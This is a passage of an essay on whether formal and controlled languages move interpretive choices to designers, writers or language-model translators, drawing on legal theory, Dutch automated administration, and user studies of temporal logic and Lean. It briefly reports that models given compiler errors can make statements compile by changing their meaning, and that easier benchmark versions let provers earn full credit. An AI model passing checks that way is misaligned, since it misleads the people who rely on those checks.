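Neither language fixes the meaning of ordinary nouns and verbs. Hoefler and Bünzli leave those meanings to external terminology databases, partly because lawmakers often want such words to stay vague. After the grammar has produced c W s₂, somebody still has to decide whether a trainee, or a drone that the inspectorate operates from its office, counts as an inspector.

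A definition can settle the trainee's case, but if Waismann is right about open texture, it cannot settle every case. Waismann writes that "we cannot foresee completely all the possible circumstances" (quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*). The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car.

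Hart thought that anyone who regulates the future has two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim" (quoted in Caputo 2026, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*). The second matters a great deal for commands, because a better definition cannot capture an intention that nobody has formed. A park authority that never thought about toy cars has not decided whether it cares more about quiet or about children's fun, and the person who gave the gate order may have no view about drones until one arrives. In such cases, Hart held, a judge makes "a fresh choice between open alternatives".

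*Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) argues that Hart and Waismann were describing different things, and that Hart's idea is closer to ordinary vagueness in legal rules. If so, a designer can deal with many of Hart's doubtful cases by adding rules, but cannot deal with Waismann's that way.

### Rules for interpreting rules

A designer could add general instructions for doubtful cases, such as "read each term in the light of the order's purpose". Lawyers call these canons of interpretation. Hart accepted that canons reduce uncertainty but denied that they could eliminate it, because they are themselves general rules in general terms. "Purpose" needs interpreting just as "vehicle" did, and so would the terms of any further rule about purposes.

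Hart's argument mostly doesn't apply to ACE's rules, although they are also rules of interpretation. Software can identify a prepositional phrase from the text and the lexicon, so nobody needs another rule to apply the attachment rule. The regress begins with words that refer to things outside the text. The argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a designer can settle vocabulary completely, but little reason to doubt that a designer can settle grammar.

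Writers on AI have recently applied similar arguments to the "constitutions", or lists of principles, that companies use to train models. Caputo, following Hart, argues that adding detail to a rule will not make it cover every new situation. He discusses an experiment that compared detailed constitutions with a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is "good for humanity". The single principle worked fairly well, though detailed principles gave better control over particular behaviours. But the meaning of "good for humanity" has to be filled in from the model's training data, so much of the principle's content comes from that data and not from the people who wrote the principle.

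Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, reaches a similar conclusion from hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation. Even with a longer list of principles, someone must decide which takes priority when two conflict and what to do when none applies. Razeghi relies on a study by Buyl and colleagues of training data in which annotators, human or AI, mark the better of two answers. In a large share of cases, the principles conflicted or favoured neither answer, so the annotator had to decide, and the label did not record why. Whatever the principles left open was therefore up to the annotators rather than the people who wrote the principles.

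A controlled language would remove a constitution's structural ambiguities, but it would not resolve a conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm, because that conflict doesn't come from grammar. Legal canons might help more, though *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that work on AI alignment rarely draws on them. If Hart is right, canons would make models' decisions more consistent but would not determine every decision.

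### Terms that a sensor can settle

A designer can avoid open texture by giving up a word's ordinary meaning. Suppose "inspector" means any badge number on a certain list that the badge reader at the gate has registered in the last five seconds, and "scanner" means a particular radio tag. The gate then operates in a closed world, where the data always determine whether a term applies. A drone without a badge is therefore not an inspector.

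The drawback is that the defined term can fail to fit the purpose it was defined for. Under this definition, a thief with a stolen badge is an inspector, and a real inspector with a broken badge is not. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a real case, the enforcement of Dutch speed limits. Before 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. In 1990 a new system moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras now record most violations, and each violation brings a fixed fine, such as the one for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit, whatever the circumstances. Drivers can appeal to the prosecutor, but a missing sign no longer reduces the fine.

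The speed camera can easily classify a driver as speeding because some circumstances that used to matter no longer count under the law. Lawmakers and system builders excluded them when they decided what to measure. Much less was lost in the memory-safety proofs, because the property people cared about already concerned the inside of a computer.

### From officials to software designers

Bovens and Zouridis's other case is the Dutch system of student grants. Officials once decided who received a grant and how large it was. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave some girls less than boys because girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

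Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the officials' freedom gradually shrank. By the early 1980s, officials mostly accepted or rejected what the computer proposed. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the case only if the student objected.

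Bovens and Zouridis argue that the discretion passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who have to choose definitions, make vague terms precise and turn statutes into decision trees. Their best evidence is the provision on travel expenses, where an administrative court rejected the interpretation that the designers had written into the algorithm. This shows the code contained a contestable reading of the law, but one example cannot show how common such readings were. The 1986 Act also laid down the assessment in great detail, so some of the officials' discretion presumably went to the legislature instead of the designers.

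*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) adds two larger cases. In 2014 a computer made 77 percent of the initial decisions on Dutch child benefit, which had just under two million claimants. Computers also decided about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns that people submit each year. The paper says that the people who build such systems have become the new front-line officials, "although they never see an individual case". Somebody had chosen each decision rule in both agencies, but the rules had accumulated in old software over many years. Even IT experts could not isolate them, so nobody could say exactly what they all were. Other agencies reuse the tax authority's figure for a person's income, so a definition written for one purpose affects decisions that the people who wrote it may never have considered.

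Not everyone agrees that the discretion moved. Zouridis and colleagues report a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that officials in such agencies kept room for interpretation and that the technology concealed it. In complicated areas of law, officials can still influence a result through the information they enter. Ministers and senior managers also keep formal authority over the software. The evidence that designers gained discretion is therefore stronger than the evidence that officials lost all of theirs.

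### Writing law as code

Rules as Code is a movement to draft legislation and policy in a form that computers can process. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver thinks some versions improve the law, such as by finding logical errors in a draft. Other versions execute the rules. The Dutch tax authority, for example, calculates tax with RegelSpraak, a controlled form of Dutch in which each rule states a result and the conditions for it.

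Diver's main objection is that encoding a statute means choosing one interpretation before any case arises. Ordinarily, people interpret a statute when they apply it, and a court has the last word. When software applies the statute, programmers have already done much of the interpreting, and they have no constitutional authority to decide what the law means. Diver cites a Child Poverty Action Group report on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The group found that the interpretation built into the software diverged from the legislation and that staff were not free to work around the errors. It also thought that careful design could have avoided some of these problems, so the case is a weaker argument against encoding itself.

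Diver also worries that lawmakers who know a rule has to run on a computer may neglect policies that are hard to formalise. Diver calls the strongest form of this worry "somewhat extreme" and presents it as a risk rather than a finding. A milder form of the effect already exists in Denmark, where official policy favours simple rules and unambiguous terms so that agencies can automate more decisions.

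Controlled Legal German provides a small example of the same effect. A Swiss regulation grants an employee 530 francs "upon the birth of a child". Read literally, this covers the birth of any child, and Hoefler and Bünzli calculate that with about 216,000 births a day worldwide, each employee would be due 114,480,000 francs daily. Their language rejects the sentence because nothing connects the child to the employee. A drafter could repair it by adding "toward whom he or she has parental duties". That excludes biological parents who have no duty of support and includes foster parents, which Hoefler and Bünzli regard as closing a loophole. The result may well be better policy, but a grammar rule prompted the change in who receives the money.

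### One decision for every case

A designer who attaches "with" to the verb decides how to read every user's sentences of that form, before anyone knows what they will be about. The advantages are that the designer cannot single out a particular student for having a car, anyone who knows the rule can predict its result, and changing the rule corrects every later case. But a gatekeeper who misunderstands an order makes one mistake at one gate, whereas a mistake in the rule will be repeated at every gate that uses it. The designer also lacks the facts that would often make the choice easy for a gatekeeper.

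Bovens and Zouridis conclude that building such systems is a form of legislation, which parliaments should be able to check. They want the public to have access to the decision trees, and they propose hardship clauses that let citizens point out circumstances the algorithm leaves out. ACE already does well on openness because its designers have published its rules.

ACE's designers also have less power over its users than the Dutch designers had over students. A student could not get a different grant by describing the same circumstances in other words, but an ACE user who dislikes the result of a rule can usually rephrase the sentence. To do so, they have to notice that it did not mean what they intended.

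## The case that the choice moves to the person writing the command

A gatekeeper who hears an order does most of the interpreting. A machine that doesn't guess leaves that work to whoever phrases the order. The writer has to find a sentence that the language accepts and whose single meaning is the one they want. If they pick a similar sentence by mistake, the machine will carry that one out exactly. Dijkstra's narrow interface saves work on both sides only if people can find the right sentence.

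### Easy to read, hard to write

An English speaker can usually follow an ACE text at first sight, but writing one requires knowing which English sentences ACE leaves out, and ordinary knowledge of English doesn't help with that. People who work on controlled languages call this the writability problem. For example, "John likes Mary. They are in London" is good English, but ACE rejects it because "they" in ACE cannot refer to two separate phrases at once.

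Designers have tried several remedies. The parser can return an error message, but a sentence can break the grammar in many ways, and the software can't reliably determine which permitted sentence the writer intended. A predictive editor lists the words that can come next after each word, so the writer can build only sentences the grammar accepts. ACE's software also shows the user a paraphrase of each accepted sentence.

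Error messages and predictive editors help a writer produce a sentence that the grammar accepts. They don't help with "John enters a card with a code", which is correct ACE but may not mean what the writer intended. Only the paraphrase can reveal that mismatch, and the writer has to read it closely enough to notice.

Greenman and colleagues came across a clear example in Electrum, a specification language that spells LTL's operators as English words. Its word for "in the next state" was "after". They asked students to formalise a rule for the red light: each time it is lit, it must go dark one state later and light up again one state after that. One answer was:

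- always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)

This reads naturally because "after" joins two clauses in English. In Electrum it applies only to what follows it, and the language silently inserted an "and" between any two terms separated only by a space. The formula therefore required the light to be on and off in the same state, which is impossible, but the software accepted it as well formed. The researchers renamed the operator "next_state" in their own course. They also reported the problem to the board that oversees Alloy, the tool Electrum extends, and the board agreed to insert the hidden "and" only at line breaks, which makes this formula a syntax error.

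That is probably the most useful thing a designer can do for a writer, since a rejected sentence does no harm. It also suggests a drawback of making formal languages look like English, because people read familiar words with their usual meanings.

### How often people write the wrong formula

Greenman and colleagues began their study of LTL after two of them heard a roboticist introduce the logic to an audience that partly knew it. The introduction contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience spotted it. The study ran in four rounds over two years:

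- In 2020, 90 students on an applied logic course invented questions and answered each other's. Their wrong answers suggested 15 possible misconceptions to test.
- In 2021, 57 students on the same course answered 19 questions about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.
- Later that year, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, most of them in formal methods, each answered nine of those questions.
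- In 2022, 11 more students answered similar questions about a toy locomotive while explaining their reasoning aloud.

From the second round on, participants did three tasks. They wrote a formula for an English sentence, described a formula in English, and judged whether a formula was true of a given sequence of states, which logicians call a trace. The shares of wrong answers in the two translation tasks were:

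| | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

People made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them, and a person giving commands has to write. The sentences were also short, and they were about a few lights or the parts of a locomotive.

The study's artificial conditions could have made the numbers too high or too low. Participants had no real system in mind and were not supposed to use software that might have exposed a mistake. But such software compares a formula with a system, so it would not detect a mistake that the same person had made in both. The researchers' 28 percent figure is based on only 58 formulas.

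*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, found the same pattern in other groups. It tested two classes that had studied these logics, attendees of a research symposium on them, and beginners on an embedded systems course. Writing formulas was the hardest task for the beginners, who got 63 to 66 percent wrong, and for the symposium attendees. The attendees got 34 percent wrong even though they do research on the logic, but many were working against a 15-minute limit. The two classes got 21 and 25 percent wrong. The groups answered different sets of questions, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

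### What the mistakes would do to the gate

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". An LTL formula with no temporal operator in front concerns only the first state. "Whenever the red light is on, the blue light will be on then or later" is G(r → F b). Without the G, the formula is satisfied if the red light is off in the first state, whatever happens later. The same mistake was the most common in an online tutor that Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*. Its roughly 254 users had answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions, 23 percent of them wrongly, and 29 percent of the wrong answers were consistent with overlooking a G or imagining one.

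A person who wants the gate order to apply to every inspection might write c W s. That formula has no effect after the first sighting, so the gate could then stand open all night. The obvious repair is G(c W s), which applies the order at every moment, but this is equivalent to G(c ∨ s), which means that at every moment either the gate is closed or the guard is seeing the inspector. The gate would have to be shut again as soon as the guard looked away, even with the inspector still in the gateway. To avoid that, the writer has to add another condition, such as the inspector having passed through.

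Another mistake concerns F. When asked to write that the red light is on in exactly one state, 15 students and some of the researchers wrote something like F(r ∧ X G ¬r). They seem to have thought F picks out the first red state. The formula only requires a red state with no red state after it, so the light can also be on in any number of earlier states. A correct version is ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r).

Around half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, treated the strong until as the weak one. Someone with this misconception who wants to allow for no inspector coming would write c U s, which requires one to come. Software that designs a controller for a gate motor should report that no controller can guarantee this formula, so the writer will learn of the mistake before it does any damage. A machine that could fetch an inspector would have no problem to report, so the same mistake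 becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable.

The opposite confusion, expecting the gate to open once the "until" condition is met, comes from English. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two sentences. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops, but "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" does not mean that the robot leaves as soon as the battery is full. Listeners tell the two apart by what they know about docks and motors. LTL uses the same U for both, so the writer has to state explicitly that the motor stops, as in `on U (¬on ∧ dest)`.

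Greenman and colleagues distinguish a mistake, which might come from tiredness or a slip of the hand, from a misconception, which is a wrong idea about what the language means. Taking more care does not correct a misconception. A tired writer who rereads c U s the next morning may catch a slip, but a writer who believes that U is weak will reread the formula and think it is correct.

Specialists make such mistakes too. Greenman and colleagues describe G(r) U ¬r, a formula that students often wrote, as unsatisfiable. But by the definition in their appendix, it is true of every trace that starts with the red light off, because ¬r holds in the first state and there is no earlier state in which G(r) would have to hold.

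### Approving a specification

If people often write the wrong formula, someone needs to catch the error before a machine acts on it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people catch such errors. They recruited 62 adults, some from a general volunteer pool and some from formal methods research groups, and taught them the notation of signal temporal logic and the rules of a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each participant then judged whether each of 30 specifications for the blue team's robots was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it won the game, was impossible to satisfy, or allowed plans in which blue loses.

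Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

The errors leaned heavily towards approval. Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, but the reverse was true on specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone checking the gate order could easily do the same. They would picture an ordinary morning, when an inspector arrives with the scanner and the gate opens, see that c W s₂ allows this, and approve the formula without asking whether it also allows a gate that never opens.

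Participants were very slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to make confidence a practical guide to correctness. The 13 who knew formal methods well showed no significant difference.

Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some with the symbols translated into indented English text, and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, and several said it was closer to natural language, but they were not significantly more accurate with it. This result, the most relevant one for controlled languages, casts doubt on the paraphrase as a safeguard, because the user also approves a paraphrase's meaning by reading it in English. The parallel isn't exact. Replacing symbols with words one by one produces clumsier sentences than good ACE, and the participants had to think through every plan a rule permits as well as understand the rule, whereas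 a user checking ACE's paraphrase of "with a code" only has to notice a pair of brackets.

Siu and colleagues decline to predict from these results how people would perform with real robots. Nobody in the experiment faced a penalty for approving a dangerous plan, and almost all the participants were new to this kind of checking. They do criticize the research literature. None of the 25 papers they found from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as a way to make systems understandable to people had tested that claim on anyone besides the paper's own authors.

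A follow-up from the same group, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether active learning improved accuracy by comparing participants who had no active learning, active learning, or active learning with feedback. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 45 percent in the earlier study, but the three conditions did not differ significantly, so the teaching method does not explain the improvement.

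### Evidence that people can manage

Kuhn, whose survey of controlled languages supplied the opening definition, also tested how well people understand ACE, and the results look much better. The test showed 64 people with no higher education in logic or computer science a diagram of a small world, with arrows for the relations between individuals, and asked them whether sentences about it were true. They classified about 91 percent of the ACE sentences correctly, against about 86 percent in a comparison language modelled on a keyword notation that specialists use for knowledge bases. Guessing would have given 50 percent. Participants also needed less time with ACE.

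So people with almost no preparation can read controlled English accurately, and somewhat better than a more technical notation. It is less clear how much this helps the writer. Kuhn's participants judged sentences against one given situation, which is close to the trace task, the easiest task in the LTL studies. At the symposium, 8 percent of answers to that task were wrong, compared with 34 percent of the formulas people wrote. Kuhn's participants did not have to choose a sentence, and the sentences did not involve "until".

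Experience helps as well. In the first study, the researchers made fewer errors than the students in both translation tasks. One of the two classes in the follow-up had answered the original LTL questions as homework after a single lecture, and 92 percent of its answers were right. In the capture-the-flag experiment, familiarity with formal methods correlated modestly with higher scores (0.28).

According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter's older work on Z, another specification language, found that computer scientists who knew Z still reasoned about it with habits from ordinary language, especially when a specification mentioned real-world things. Years of practice predicted accuracy best, and short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. Bollin's students recognised Z's symbols 89 percent of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63 percent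 of the time.

These results make it implausible that a controlled language spares its users the effort of learning a formal one. Users can probably skip the symbols, but they still have to learn what the sentences don't rule out. The studies suggest that years of practice help more with this than a few days of instruction. Vinter's finding about real-world things is also awkward for ACE, whose texts often mention drivers and trains.

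### Discretion, or only effort and error

An ACE sentence has one reading, so its writer has no interpretive discretion. They choose which sentence to write, as anyone who gives an order does. If the writer is also the person whose wishes count, such as the owner of a gate, deciding that the inspector should carry the scanner takes no decision away from anyone else. Dutch system designers, by contrast, chose a reading of a statute that parliament had passed.

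The LTL experiments help separate the two things, because participants had to formalise sentences that someone else had written. In the second round, 18 of the 285 formulas were correct for a reasonable reading that the researchers had not intended. The researchers intended "Blue will turn on" to mean F b, which is true if the light is on now or later. Some students wrote ¬b ∧ F b, which also requires the light to be off first. Those students were exercising discretion as translators. After the researchers reworded the questions, only one of the 58 formulas in the third round was of this kind. Most of the other wrong formulas matched no sensible reading of the English, so they were errors. An employee who writes commands on a manager's behalf is in the same position as the students and has some discretion.

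Even so, errors affect who decides. When a writer doesn't know a rule, the designer's default determines the outcome. A writer who assumes that "with the scanner" describes the inspector gets the reading chosen by the designer of ACE, in which the guard has the scanner. Other errors produce an outcome that nobody chose. If the gate stands open all night because a G was missing, neither the writer nor the designer of LTL wanted that. In such a case it is misleading to say that the choice moved to the writer, who is responsible for the outcome but didn't choose it.

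The formal language does help a skilled writer. A writer who knows both versions of "until" has to ask whether the inspector must ever come. An order in English would not have prompted that question, and the gatekeeper would have answered it alone. For such a writer, the formal language moves the decision from the listener to the speaker, who is usually better placed to make it.

Skill does not help with situations the writer never thought about. If the guard goes home ill, there will be no sighting, so under c W s₂ the gate must stay closed however many inspectors arrive with scanners. The formula settles this case even though the writer never considered it. If asked, the writer might say that any member of staff will do, that security comes first, or that they have no idea. Hart's "relative indeterminacy of aim" describes the last answer. The formula does not specify other matters, such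 as how long the gate should stay open after a sighting, so the executor chooses.

It is a stretch to call this the writer's choice, because the writer chose the sentence without choosing what it does when the guard is ill. Software can show people such cases, and Prasad, Austen and colleagues report in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* that judging concrete scenarios also shows users where their own request was unclear. But a tool that compares candidate formulas can only show cases on which the candidates disagree. If all of them keep the gate shut when the guard has gone home, the user will never be shown that case.

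## The case that the choice moves to a language-model translator

A person who wants a formal specification can now describe what they want in ordinary English, have a language model write the formula or program, and give the result to a tool that checks or executes it mechanically. They no longer have to remember where ACE attaches "with" or which "until" is the strong one. The tool still has nothing to interpret, but the English had several readings and the formula has one, so the translation involved a choice that the person may not know about.

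Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives two reasons why this arrangement widens the intent gap. Language models write code faster than people can review it, and because the code looks right, its errors are harder to spot than those in human-written code. Some developers now accept generated code with little or no review, a practice known as "vibe coding". Lahiri, a Microsoft researcher, wants models to write checkable specifications as well, so that people can check the code against them. The model then has to interpret the request when it writes the specification.

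### Two ways to remove duplicates

Lahiri's main example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A typical model responds with a line of Python that keeps one copy. That is probably what most people want, but someone who wanted only the unrepeated numbers gets a program that runs without errors and returns the wrong list. A human programmer could ask, or might know what the list is for, but a model that has to return one program must pick one reading.

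A postcondition, a condition that a program's output must satisfy, makes the difference between the readings explicit to anyone who can follow it. For the less common reading, it requires the output to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input, and no others. But it doesn't help anyone choose between the readings, because whoever writes the postcondition has to choose first.

A specification can also leave out part of a request whose meaning is clear. Asked for the elements that two lists have in common, GPT-4 wrote a specification in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. It had two conditions:

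- Every number in the result is in both lists.
- No number appears in the result twice.

Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains no number that could break either condition. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" in the top condition fixes this, because a number must then be in the result exactly when it is in both lists.

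### Soundness, completeness and who decides what is correct

Lahiri defines two properties that expose this kind of fault. A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Tests, which pair an input with a correct output, can measure both. A sound specification holds for every pair. To measure completeness, the tester alters the outputs and calculates the share that the specification rejects.

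Suppose the two lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], so the correct result is [2, 3]. The table adds four altered results.

| Result | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (correct) | accepts | accepts |
| [2, 3, 5] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |

Both specifications are sound on this test. GPT-4's is 50 percent complete on these four alterations, and the corrected one is 100 percent complete. Lahiri ran automated measurements of this kind on the full set of specifications and found three that the experts had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies they had missed.

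The same measurements work on the gate command if a day's events count as an output. The formula c W s₂ accepts a morning on which the inspector arrives with the scanner and the gate opens, so it is sound on that test. It also accepts a day on which the guard sees the inspector with the scanner and the gate stays shut. The formula is incomplete if the owner wanted the gate to open, but has no fault if the owner only wanted it kept closed up to that point, and neither the formula nor the English settles which the owner wanted.

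Lahiri concludes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers. A model can write the tests too, but then its reading of the request determines both the specification and the tests that check it. A model that takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number would presumably also give [1, 2, 3, 4] as the expected output, so its specification would pass.

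### How a listener gets from words to a meaning

The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed a mathematical account of how listeners choose among meanings in 2012. Under their rational speech act model, a listener works backwards from the words to what the speaker probably meant:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

The left-hand side is the probability of a meaning once the listener has heard the words. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener multiplies the terms on the right for each possible meaning and then scales the results to add up to 1. P(words | meaning) is the chance that a speaker with that meaning would choose those words. Speakers in the model prefer informative words, so a meaning is less likely if the speaker could have expressed it much more clearly. P(meaning), the prior, is how likely that meaning was before the speaker said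 anything.

Suppose speakers phrase the gate command as "the guard sees the inspector with the scanner" 40 percent of the time when they mean that the guard has the scanner, and 60 percent of the time when they mean that the inspector has it. These figures and the priors in the table are invented, but the calculation is the one the model uses.

| What the listener knows about the site | Prior: guard / inspector has it | After hearing the words |
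|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% / 50% | 40% / 60% |
| The guard operates a scanner beside the gate | 90% / 10% | 86% / 14% |
| Inspectors carry handheld scanners | 10% / 90% | 7% / 93% |

For the middle row, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and 0.36 is 86 percent of the total. The most probable reading of the same sentence changes between sites only because the prior changes, and the prior is an assumption about what people at such a site want. The prior matters even more for the question of whether the gate has to open. A speaker would probably use the same words either way, so P(words | meaning) is equal for both answers and the listener's conclusion is the prior. A human gatekeeper opens the gate because people rarely want a gate that never opens.

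The model also describes precisely what a controlled language does. If every writer knows ACE's rule for "with", nobody who means that the inspector has the scanner will use this phrase. P(words | meaning) is then zero for that reading, the guard has the scanner with probability 1, and the prior drops out. This is the removal view, but it depends on writers knowing the rule. If one in five forgets it and uses the phrase as in ordinary English, P(words | meaning) for the inspector reading becomes 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. At the site with handheld scanners, the inspector reading then has 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.108, and the guard reading has 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. So 73 percent of the people who write this sentence there mean that the inspector has the scanner, but the ACE parser always reads it as saying that the guard does.

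That is the best argument for a translator that guesses. A translator with information about the site would get most of these sentences right, whether or not its guess counts as modelling the speaker's mind. But nobody can look up a language model's prior the way they can look up ACE's rules. Lahiri holds that a model resolves ambiguities by matching statistical patterns in its training data, without any grounding in what the particular user wants. This claim seems too strong for a model that is given the site's plans or the earlier conversation. When a model is given only the sentence, its prior has to come from what other people have written.

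### What models do with ambiguous requirements

Recent models translate English into temporal logic well. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and collected five attempts at each, for 450 formulas. With only two worked examples, 83 percent of GPT 5.2's attempts and 81 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's were correct. Newer models have replaced both, and 15 requirements are too few to rank the models.

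How long or complicated a requirement was mattered less than what kind of thing it said. All six models always succeeded on one that the researchers had rated hard, about repeating a failed connection until one of several things happened. They did worst on one that allowed manual override except under two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. Only 17 percent of the formulas were right. A typical wrong one was:

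- G((mode ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X override)

This formula requires the system to permit override when neither condition holds. It requires nothing when either holds, so a system that always permits override satisfies it. The formula therefore omits the prohibition, which was presumably the point of the requirement. Another requirement allowed the user who started a call to talk and the others only to listen. Many formulas for it covered the talker or the listeners but not both.

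These are errors, since the formulas match no sensible reading of the English. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGuard*, make it possible to separate such errors from discretion. They used a small open model with 14 billion parameters to translate 36 difficult sentences that already had an expert's formula. When they removed stored examples that overlapped with the test, the model matched the expert on 50 percent. When they also accepted other plausible readings, the score rose to 64 percent. So five of the 18 apparent errors were reasonable readings that the expert hadn't chosen.

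One of the sentences was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." The condition could mean that a and b are both false, or that at least one of them is false. The system looks up stored translations of similar sentences and adds them to the prompt, and the model's reading depended on which examples were stored. With a near-copy of this sentence in the store, the model produced the expert's formula, which requires only one of them to be false. Without it, the model took both to be false. When the researchers edited the stored formula so that c had to come strictly later, the model's output changed in the same way.

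In a system like this, whoever maintains the store of examples has much the same power as the designer of a controlled language. They can fix a reading for every later user, and a company could use this to enforce its own conventions. But a stored example is much less visible than a published rule, and it affects whichever sentences the software rates as similar.

Ambiguity can also disappear without anyone deciding which reading is meant. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tested language models on translating sentences into a logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about. When a sentence could be about the members of a group separately or together, like Schwertel's girls lifting a table, the models were supposed to return both readings. They most often merged the two into one formula or returned only one.

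A translator that ranks the readings makes the choice more visible, but its ranking may have little to do with what the user cares about. For "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", the parser that Fushimi and colleagues use gave 68 percent to the reading on which the robot may drive through A on its way to B, and 32 percent to the one on which it must stay out of A throughout. In all five of their ambiguous commands, the reading that kept the robot out of A throughout ranked below another reading. For a command to reach B and then C, each within a set time, while avoiding A, it got 1 percent. These scores reflect how English phrases usually attach to one another. If A is a stairwell, most users would want the cautious reading even if they thought the other more likely, because a fall is much worse than a needless detour. A system that outputs only the top-scoring formula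 would give those users the wrong reading for all five commands.

### Formal statements that compile but say something else

Researchers have also studied mistranslation closely in computer-checked mathematics. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a widely used set of mathematical problems and found 16 whose Lean versions were impossible to prove, for reasons such as missing brackets. Other Lean versions were easier than the original problems, and an AI system that proved one still got full credit.

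Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often language models produce Lean that compiles but mistranslates the original statement. They gave several systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate. Their own system, in which GPT-5.2 could search Lean's mathematical library and read the compiler's error messages, produced valid Lean for 87 percent of the statements. Two other checks, with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, accepted only 58 percent of the 227 as faithful. Human reviewers then looked at all 67 statements that compiled but failed those checks, and a majority confirmed that 54 were mistranslations.

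One of the statements was that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each member. The Lean version looks like a word-for-word translation, but it is false. Lean's library defines the "inverse" of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets all the conditions but doesn't contain the identity. A mathematician would assume that the matrices are invertible. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even experts may disagree on whether a formal text matches an informal one.

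Access to the compiler's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain consisted of statements that the judges rejected. The compiler checks only whether a text is valid Lean, so a model can remove the errors by changing what the statement means.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes. On a single attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got valid Lean for 94 and 96 percent of the statements, and GPT-5.2 as judge accepted 83 percent for each. GPT-5.2 itself had managed 21 percent on a single attempt. Two newer models reviewed the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 rejected and classed only four as real errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested that review against human judgements, it missed about one error in six. The models may also have seen these public textbooks in training, but the improvement is too large for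 either problem to explain. Research papers seem to be harder. In OpenAI's October release, 13 percent of the checked files still stated the wrong theorem.

What remained was partly a matter of discretion. In 18 of the rejected cases, the reviewing models traced the rejection at least partly to the textbook statement, which was ambiguous, false as written or missing some context. A translator can copy such a fault or repair it without being asked, and a reader could reasonably object to either. Better models will still have to make this choice, because it arises from faults in the source text.

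### Different models, different readings

If every model read a sentence the same way, people could learn that reading as they learn ACE's rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tested how consistently models interpret rules for AI behaviour, rather than commands. Five open models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic used to train Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", there was such disagreement in more than 85 percent.

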